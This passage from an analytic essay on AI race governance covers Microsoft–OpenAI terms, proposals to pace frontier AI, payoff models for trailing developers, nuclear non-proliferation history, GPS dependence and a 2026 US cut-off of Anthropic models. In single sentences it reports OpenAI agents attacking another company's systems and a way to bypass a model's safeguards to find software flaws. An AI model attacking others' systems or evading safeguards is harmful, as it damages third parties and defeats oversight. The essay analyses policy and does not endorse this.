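Microsoft started investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a share of its revenue and a licence to its technology. The licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. This clause protected OpenAI's mission from a powerful investor, but it meant that Microsoft could lose access just when the technology became most valuable.

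OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed much of that risk. Microsoft (2025) announced that it held about 27% of the new for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. The two companies changed the terms again in April 2026.

| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
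|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Excludes AGI | Runs through 2032 and includes models built after AGI | Runs through 2032, but rivals can have licences too |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030 up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI builds |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | A share of revenue | None |

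Microsoft (2026) says OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) reads this as the end of the AGI clause, although the companies had said in February that their definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged.

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI's payments are 20% of its revenue, up to a cap that the companies have not disclosed. Microsoft might accept a cap in exchange for more certain payments. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI would owe it 10 a year for five years, but with an even chance that the payments would end after two years because the panel had verified AGI. Microsoft could expect 20 from the first two years and 15 from the other three, or 35 in total. A certain 40 would be worth more to it, even though it is less than the full 50.

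In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud service. OpenAI wanted to work with other cloud companies, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon had already planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft traded the power that exclusivity had given it over some of OpenAI's business for lower costs and payments that no longer depended on how AGI was defined.

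Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI's equity, but the nonprofit controls the company. The October terms let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI arrived, it had to stay within limits on computing power, but these were well above what developers used to train the leading models of the time. Microsoft therefore had access to a leader's models and, in case that access proved inadequate, a programme of its own, which a laggard would give up by agreeing to stop racing.

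### What the pacing proposals offer a rival

Musk and Microsoft were bargaining over a single company. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made proposals for the whole industry, after AI systems had begun to speed up AI research and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, sets out three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
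2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that the government could block unsafe models, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

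OpenAI's proposal from the same month would set a series of capability thresholds. To pass one, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It also suggests making the first threshold depend on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and wants shared standards so that careful developers do not fall behind.

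Both companies propose a rule that would slow every developer, and neither proposes to pay a rival for slowing down. The rule may be enough without payment, because a developer that slows down along with its rivals still has a chance of winning, whereas the laggard in the worked example had to give up its 0.3 chance altogether.

The laggard must believe that the leader is slowing down too. Suppose a disaster would cost it a further 1,000, and the risk is 5% if both race, 3% if only one does and 1% if both slow down. The laggard's chance of winning stays at 0.3 if both do the same, rises to 0.4 if only the leader slows down and falls to 0.1 if only the laggard does. With the earlier stakes and costs, its payoffs are:

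| | Leader slows down | Leader races |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard slows down | −25 | −75 |
| Laggard races | −30 | −65 |

The laggard should slow down only if it thinks the leader is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Embedded evaluators could make it that confident without any payment. But if racing while the leader slowed down helped the laggard more than these figures assume, it might race even when it was sure the leader would slow down. If its chance of winning were 0.5 instead of 0.4, racing would be worth −15, better than the −25 from slowing down together. The evaluators would then have to trigger a penalty for breaches as well as report them.

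This can work only if the evaluators see enough and rivals learn what they find. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company trailing by a few months has particular reason to want thorough access for evaluators, while leaks are a particular worry for the leader. An opinion piece in The American Conservative, *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, questions the evaluators' independence and claims that Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

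The wording of a speed limit could matter as much to a laggard as a payment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the November essay, reports that Anthropic now keeps any new model "that advances the frontier" out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. If a law imposed a 90-day wait only on models better than any rival's, a company three months behind could finish an equally good model, which would be exempt, as the leader's wait ended. Both could then start using their models for research at the same time. If every company had to wait 90 days after each new model, the leader would keep its three-month head start. Laggards should prefer the first rule, and leaders will probably lobby for the second.

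Anthropic has already accepted some disadvantage without a law requiring it. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he first proposed slowing down. A common limit would let Anthropic slow down without giving rivals a chance to overtake it. Thresholds that require expensive safeguards might even force a poorer company out of the race, with no compensation for its lost chance of winning.

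China would get even less. Amodei wants to cooperate with it on safety but keep American export controls on chips. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from governing AI.

### What it would take for a trailing company to stop

Musk, whose xAI was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed Amodei's September essay with the words "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases is a much smaller concession than stopping research, and it would suit a company with weaker products, because the leaders would have to keep selling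 older models while everyone's research continued.

Money could probably satisfy most investors. xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and those investors would presumably want at least that much back, plus something for giving up the chance of a far larger return. But a founder who controls the votes can refuse such a deal on everyone's behalf, and Musk had already turned down shares in OpenAI that came without control.

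Antitrust law also makes it difficult for the leader to pay. American courts treat agreements between competitors to divide a market as illegal whatever their purpose, and paying a rival to leave closely resembles such an agreement. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) the Supreme Court held that even a patent owner can break the law by paying a competitor to stay out of its market. The conditional payout that worked best in the worked example is therefore the legally riskiest one for two companies to agree on by themselves. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress could grant an exemption or impose the limits itself, and a government could pay the laggard directly. The leader could try to buy the laggard, but competition authorities might block the purchase.

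The company's researchers would need a reason to stop as well. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers have signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Many might accept a limit that applied everywhere, but if only their own employer stopped, they could join a competitor or start one. After leaving OpenAI, Musk founded xAI and Amodei co-founded Anthropic. California, where many developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from working for competitors. Musk evidently saw the danger in 2017, when he asked Brockman and Sutskever to promise not to quit for a time and not to recruit OpenAI's staff.

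A company with a public mission might accept less money to stop racing if it trusted the winner. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, and OpenAI would have to judge both the rival's chances and its values. Sutskever and Brockman had worked with Musk for almost two years when they decided they could not trust him with AGI. They would have known far less about the head of a competing company, and a leader they did trust might later be replaced. A laggard with the same concerns would want some continuing power over the winner, such as seats on its board or a veto over changes to its mission.

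## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: civilian technology in exchange for restraint

More than 180 states have promised to leave nuclear weapons to five others, whereas Sutskever and Brockman refused to trust Musk with AGI. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, the non-nuclear states receive access to civilian nuclear technology in return, but no vote or veto over the five states' arsenals.

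### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

After 1945 the United States tried to keep its nuclear knowledge secret. By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own bombs, and the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control, had failed. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would put it to use in medicine, farming and electricity generation.

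The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but became an inspector and adviser rather than a bank for nuclear fuel. Meanwhile, the United States and other suppliers made agreements with individual countries, trained their scientists and provided research reactors. A recipient usually promised to use that equipment peacefully, but it did not have to give up nuclear weapons altogether.

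In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper that also models AI races, describes how other states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. Several of these states could probably have built a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers could not ignore them and began revising the draft in the second half of 1967.

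In the final text, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. Article IV commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. Article VI obliges them "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

The historian Dane Swango denies that the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint. Washington did not commit in 1968 to helping states that renounced the bomb, and it shared technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. But Stafford and Trager point out that Swango also records that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies refused to join without something in return. The promise of technology could therefore help persuade them to sign even if Washington never saw it as part of a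 trade.

### What the receiving states could not control

Non-nuclear states sit on the IAEA's board and vote on inspections and technical help. Like recipients of the Multilateral Fund, they have a say over the compensation but not over what the leading states do. The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept inspections, and each can veto any amendment.

The treaty initially ran for 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to renew it. This gave the non-nuclear states collective leverage, because they could have insisted on a short extension and made the next one depend on disarmament. Instead, the members extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted political commitments, including one to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests. Negotiators finished that treaty in 1996, but it has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified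 it.

Courts have not enforced Article VI either. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, took Britain to the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament as the article requires. The judges split eight to eight on whether they had jurisdiction, and the court's president ended the case with his casting vote. A laggard that accepts a similar promise from an AI leader should ask who could enforce it.

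### India's CIRUS reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. The reactor, named CIRUS after the three countries, started up in 1960. It could run on natural uranium, which India had, so Canada could not stop it by withholding fuel. It also produced enough plutonium each year for one or two bombs. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement included no inspections. India then built a plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel.

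On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The label was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States had experimented with nuclear explosives for digging, and the NPT promised members the benefits of such explosions. Canada had warned India that it would regard a test as a breach of their agreement, but the agreement did not define "peaceful", and India had never signed the NPT.

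Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the 1974 test and ended it in 1976, but it could not take back the reactor it had supplied, which ran until 2010. The main suppliers formed a group to coordinate their export rules. Most of them also began to help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements. According to research Stafford and Trager cite, this change persuaded some states to join the NPT. In 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from this condition. India now has both the bomb and civilian nuclear trade, which gives other states less reason to keep the bargain.

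### Whether civilian help spreads the bomb

To test whether CIRUS was an exception, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. His statistical analysis in *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) showed that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research or power reactor raised the likelihood that weapons would spread.

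Four scholars responded in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had found in another study that the dangerous help was "sensitive" assistance, such as plants for separating plutonium or enriching uranium. Cause and effect are also hard to tell apart, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help.

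Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than those without to seek or acquire weapons. He argues that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but also attracts foreign attention, so other countries are more likely to notice a secret weapons effort. A country that depends on imported fuel and reactors also has more to lose from sanctions.

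The two findings conflict less than they seem to. CIRUS generated no electricity, so it is a clear case of the cooperation Fuhrmann studied but not of the energy programmes Miller studied. Foreign help can also greatly raise the risk of a weapons programme and still leave that risk low. Suppose a country has a 0.1% chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and foreign help triples it. Over thirty years, its chance rises from about 3% to about 9%. A supplier could then fairly say that its help rarely leads to a bomb, even though the help triples the risk.

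About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, according to Stafford and Trager, and nine have them. So most countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to. The dispute between Fuhrmann and Miller doesn't settle whether those countries held back for the sake of civilian technology.

### Protection and pressure

Canada sold Taiwan a reactor of much the same design as India's CIRUS, and by the 1980s Taiwan had a secret weapons programme. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist working for the CIA brought out evidence of it, the United States made Taiwan shut the reactor down. Taiwan relied on the United States for arms, fuel for its power stations and protection against China. India did not depend on any supplier to that extent. It had asked the nuclear powers for protection after China's first nuclear test in 1964 but failed to get a satisfactory guarantee.

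South Korea's case shows how civilian technology and military protection can together encourage restraint. In 1975, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium. Washington threatened to block loans for the country's next power reactor and warned that the wider alliance was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. The reactor loans gave Washington some leverage, consistent with Miller's argument, but a government facing North Korea probably worried more about losing American troops.

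*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) gives most of the credit for nuclear restraint to the great powers' guarantees and threats. Those threats can include force. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) finds that states are more likely to attack a nuclear programme if they expect its owner to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, an NPT member.

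After the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, though Moscow controlled their launch. Ukraine gave them up in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. The fuel arrived, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Stafford and Trager count Ukraine among the countries that civilian help appears to have persuaded. That may be true, but the fuel did not replace the security Ukraine lost when the assurances failed.

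Civilian technology probably did most to win over states that had little use for a bomb, because it made an unequal treaty easier to defend at home. For states with a dangerous neighbour, protection and pressure look much more important. Neither protection nor pressure is likely to work on a great power that is losing an AI race. China, for example, could not rely on an American guarantee to protect it from the United States. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute.

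### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out of the race

Stafford and Trager ask whether an AI leader could keep a rival from racing by sharing some of its technology. In their model, two states research ordinary AI until one discovery, which nobody can identify in advance, turns out to be transformative. The state that makes it gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

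Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. The leader keeps the final, transformative discovery for itself.

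Whether both sides accept the deal can depend on how far behind the laggard is. In one of the paper's numerical examples, each period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative. The harm from losing is four times the benefit from winning in each period. Both sides accept only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to win. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries and risk a race that it will probably win. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

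The effect appears when ordinary AI is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching. If ordinary AI is worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind accepts a deal or gives up. If it is worth too much, no deal works. The effect also requires that discoveries come fairly quickly, that each has only a small chance of being transformative, and that the stakes are high, which makes the leader more afraid of a close race. When the paper makes losing only a quarter as bad, the leader refuses to share no matter how far behind the laggard is.

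Sharing technology can work where cash fails because it preserves the laggard's ability to race. In the earlier worked example, suppose the leader pays cash year by year and its lead grows, so that the laggard's chance of winning if it resumed racing falls from 0.3 to 0.05.

| Year | Laggard's chance if it races | Value of racing to the laggard | Payout needed to stop it | Most the leader would pay |
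|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −15 | 35 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −30 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −45 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −52.5 | 0 | 0 |

By year 4 the laggard would not race even without a payout, so the leader can stop paying. Year 3 is therefore the last year in which the laggard can threaten to race. If the leader promises to pay at the end of that year, the threat will be gone by the time the money is due. If the leader pays at the start, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. A leader that expects a race in year 3 has less reason to pay in year 2, so the deal can fail in earlier years too. If the leader shares discoveries instead, the laggard's chance stays at 0.3 and the leader has the same reason to keep its word every year. Cash works in some versions of the model, including some where sharing technology fails.

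Sharing can also last without full verification. Stafford and Trager first suppose that the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard would have to pay for that research and could not openly use what it found, and an accident would expose it. If transformative AI is far off, or accidents are likely or damaging, the laggard does better to wait for the leader to share its discoveries for free. They then suppose that the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. In this case the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals, so the laggard only has to check that each one arrives. This deal can fail through bad luck if the leader goes so long without a new discovery that it has nothing left to share.

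Each of these versions blinds only one side, and according to the paper, real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating. The deal also depends on how long transformative AI takes to arrive. With the numbers above, it takes 25 periods of research on average. If each discovery had a 50% chance of being transformative, it would take five, and the laggard would have much less time to benefit from sharing. The laggard's protection against a broken promise also ends at the breakthrough, because it can no longer threaten to win. It keeps the technology it has received but has no say over what the winner does next.

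### Chips for Peace and an NPT for AI

Two proposals adapt the nuclear bargain to AI, with advanced chips taking the place of nuclear material. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests that the United States and its allies lead a group of states that regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and deny dangerous systems to outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency to set and monitor standards. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only states that met those standards could import the most advanced chips.

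| | Chips for Peace | Belfield's agency and chips agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What members receive | Cheaper access to frontier models, help adapting them, computing capacity, training or cash, according to each state's needs | Advanced chips, and help with skills, computing and access to AI |
| What they give up | Freedom to set weaker safety rules or supply outsiders; some privacy, through inspections and peer reviews | Freedom to train frontier models without risk assessments, data-centre audits and safety tests |
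| Penalty for breaking the rules | Expulsion, and loss of frontier hardware and software | No advanced chips |

Both offers are less one-sided than the NPT. A member could still develop frontier AI if it followed the rules, and the leaders would have to follow them too. O'Keefe also wants recipients to help design the benefits from the start, and suggests procedures to restrain the most powerful members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous AI development while keeping access to safe applications. The leader would also have to stop, which is a much firmer commitment than Article VI.

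CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposes something closer to Atoms for Peace. It advises the US government to support other countries' access to useful AI applications so that they want less frontier computing power of their own.

Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. But he concedes that the case for his proposals would weaken if developers learned to train frontier models with much less computing power or across many scattered sites. A state with stolen model weights could also skip the training. O'Keefe acknowledges that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A country without them might fall behind in medicine and industry as well as in frontier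 AI, so it would have more reason to resent the restrictions.

A state that depends on the leader's chips must also worry that the terms will change. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that divided the world into three groups: close allies with almost no restrictions, countries such as China and Russia that were already under a ban, and a large group in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before it was due to take effect. Most governments in the middle group probably welcomed the withdrawal, but they had no vote on either decision.

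Neither proposal has an obvious place for China. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. China is trying to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, it will lose much less if expelled and could race without the benefits the group offered.

The proposals also face a dilemma about what to share. With CIRUS in mind, a leader would want to share only what it could take back. O'Keefe also warns that a recipient must not be able to leave the agreement and keep chips or model weights. But in Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps sharing because the laggard could return to the race. A laggard that only rents access to models in the leader's data centres falls further behind each year, as it would if it took cash, until the leader no longer needs to keep the access open. To hold the leader to its promise, a laggard would need to keep some chips and researchers of its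 own, which are what the leader would most like it to give up.

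## GPS and frontier AI: benefits that the supplier can withdraw

A laggard that stops racing in return for access to the leader's models has to trust the leader to keep providing it. Governments faced a similar choice over the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellites that phones and ships use to find their position. The United States provides the civilian signal free worldwide, yet the European Union and China each built their own system.

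### Why Europe and China built their own satellites

The US military runs GPS and used to degrade the civilian signal so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. The errors could reach about 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice on 1 May 2000, and civilian receivers became up to ten times as accurate overnight. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would lack the ability to degrade the signal in this way, but American forces can still jam the civilian signal over a particular region.

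The European Commission's *Galileo*, the 1999 proposal for a European satellite navigation system, warned of "serious problems of both sovereignty and security" if Europe did not control the systems its safety depended on. It also warned of changes to the service and excessive charges. Antonio Rodotà, then head of the European Space Agency (ESA), said in Times Higher Education's *ESA Director-General warns Europe not to rely on GPS* (2002) that if the United States ran into problems elsewhere in the world, it could deny Europe full use of GPS.

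According to Times Higher Education's *'No need' for Galileo, says US* (2002), the State Department saw "no compelling need" for Galileo because it expected GPS to meet users' needs worldwide. That argument was about quality and price, but the Europeans were mainly worried about control. ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the chief reason for the project, though the Commission also wanted jobs and a share of a growing market.

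The EU's satellite navigation budget was €3.4 billion for 2007–2013, €7.1 billion for 2014–2020 and €9.0 billion for 2021–2027. These sums, which include a smaller system that corrects GPS signals over Europe, total €19.5 billion, or about €2 per EU citizen per year. The Commission had hoped that private companies would pay for most of the satellites, but its talks with them collapsed in 2007. Investors had little reason to fund a rival to GPS, which is free to use, so taxpayers paid for a system independent of it.

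China first tried to join Galileo, pledging €200 million in 2003, but the EU denied it access to the encrypted service for governments. China then concentrated on its own system, BeiDou, which has covered the globe since 2020. A 2016 Chinese white paper lists national security and economic development as BeiDou's purposes. In 2009 a retired Chinese officer told the South China Morning Post that China decided to build BeiDou after missile tests near Taiwan in 1996, when two missiles went astray. He blamed American interference with GPS, but this has never been publicly confirmed.

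Britain made the opposite choice. It had helped to pay for Galileo but lost access to the encrypted service when it left the EU. The government planned a British system at an estimated cost of £3–5 billion, cancelled it in 2020, and still relies on GPS. Britain, a close US ally, evidently found this dependence more acceptable than paying that much for its own system.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains how a generous service can leave its users unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody can interfere in your choices by using a power you do not control. He discusses a slave whose kind master never interferes. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree because he can do as he likes only with the master's permission. The slave also has reason to watch the master's moods and flatter him. If freedom meant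 only the absence of interference, the slave would be free for as long as the master stayed kind.

The words "that you do not control" matter because interference that you do control does not dominate you. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit describes someone who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard and asks the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. A friend who refuses to return it sooner interferes with the drinker but does not dominate him, because the drinker made the rule and can end it. By the same reasoning, an international limit on AI need not dominate the states under it if they share control of how it works.

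Pettit extended the idea to states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), where he says that a state could be dominated by other states, private organisations such as multinational companies, or international bodies. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni, in *What Is a Free State?* (2016), argue that a state is free when its citizens control it and no outsider dominates it. They think a globalised economy creates forms of domination that a state cannot resist alone, so free states need international institutions as well as their own borders.

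A payment gives the recipient no control over the payer, and it can make the payer more powerful. Suppose a state receives AI services worth 10 a year to it. Once it has rebuilt its hospitals and tax office around them, losing them suddenly would leave it 30 worse off. The supplier can then threaten to withdraw them to extract any concession that the state minds less than a loss of 30, such as giving up a privacy law it values at 20. If the services were twice as useful and the state relied on them twice as heavily, the supplier could demand concessions worth up to 60. Dennis and colleagues note that a state sharing benefits for geopolitical reasons may welcome this power to coerce.

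Cash paid in advance is different, because the payer cannot take it back. But a country that has spent the money and still needs foreign AI depends on whoever supplies it.

### Whether a small risk of interference matters

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer answered Pettit in separate essays in *Republicanism and Political Theory* (2008). They hold that power over someone reduces that person's freedom only to the extent that interference is probable. Kramer imagines a giant who could subdue a whole village but prefers to live alone in the hills. If there is almost no chance that he will interfere, the villagers lose almost no freedom.

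Pettit objects that a slave could then become freer by flattering his master. Carter and Kramer reply that freedom depends on which *combinations* of actions are open to a person. The slave can speak his mind or avoid a beating, but he cannot do both, and flattery doesn't change that.

Both views can be tested on a hypothetical client state that is well paid, has closed its own AI programme and uses the leader's models everywhere. The state is considering passing a privacy law that the leader dislikes and buying telecoms equipment from the leader's rival. The table gives invented probabilities that the leader will cut the state off within a year.

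| | Buys no equipment from the rival | Buys equipment from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Passes no privacy law | 0.1% | 5% |
| Passes the privacy law | 5% | 40% |

A cautious government would neither pass the law nor buy the equipment, and might go thirty years without losing access. Carter and Kramer would still not call it free, because it could not do both and still count on its AI. If all four figures were 0.1%, Carter and Kramer would consider the government nearly as free as one with its own AI. Pettit would still consider it dominated, because the leader could change the figures whenever it liked.

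The two views differ less when a deal has to last for decades. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that the leader gets a government willing to threaten a cut-off. Over 20 years, the chance of getting at least one such government is 46%, and by then the laggard may have no researchers left to rebuild a programme. So a laggard that cares only about probabilities should also want protection, unless it trusts the leader's future governments as well as the present one. Pettit's view does not rule out the deal, because domination comes in degrees on his account, and a poor country might reasonably accept some of it in return for better hospitals.

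Galileo doesn't settle the dispute. Europe built it even though the United States was unlikely to cut off its allies, which fits Pettit's view. But Galileo cost €2 per person a year and brought jobs, so even a small risk of losing GPS might have justified it.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. These export restrictions led Anthropic to disable both models. Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a limited group of customers. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

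In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it shut out Americans as well because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. An Indian software executive quoted in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* said the shutdown came less than ninety minutes after the order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

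The government had apparently learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws. Anthropic thought the problem was minor and said that other public models could find the same flaws. Either way, foreign customers had done nothing to provoke the order, so even the 0.1% for good behaviour in the client state's table is outside the state's control. The order also made no exception for allies, as Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* points out.

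For some customers, the cut-off affected security as well as convenience. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* reports that a few Indian companies and government agencies had received early access to Mythos that month and were evaluating it for cybersecurity. But the damage was limited because Anthropic's older models kept working and the cut-off lasted only 19 days.

Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after agreeing to security commitments. A group of American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to follow a transparent process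 set out in law. Such a process would make the power less arbitrary for an American company, which could challenge an order in court. A foreign government would still have no control over the law or the officials applying it.

Companies also cut customers off without a government order. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was using its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The same month, Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned firms, wherever they operated. Many people would approve of both decisions, but a state planning to depend on foreign AI has to allow for the possibility that the supplier will withdraw service on its own principles, as well as on its government's orders.

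### Who can end each kind of access

Some customers get more capable models than others. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it could find security flaws, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. A state that gets only the public version may be well served in medicine and education while other states use the restricted version to search its networks for weaknesses.

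The table compares four kinds of access. The timings are rough estimates, apart from the first two, which the June cut-off demonstrated.

| Kind of access | Who can end it | How fast | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model in the developer's cloud | The developer or its government | Hours | Its own data and past results |
| Restricted model for vetted customers | The same, and they can drop one customer at a time | Hours | Its own data and past results |
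| Rented compute abroad | The data centre's owner, the host country, or the government that controls chip exports | Hours to weeks | Any model weights it has stored elsewhere |
| Its own compute at home | Nobody at once, but the chip-exporting government can stop new supplies | Months to years | The chips, until they fail or become obsolete |

Hosting a data centre doesn't guarantee a country the use of it, because a foreign company that runs it may be able to shut the machines down from abroad. The large AI campus that Abu Dhabi announced with the United States in May 2025 may carry this risk, because American companies are to operate much of its computing power.

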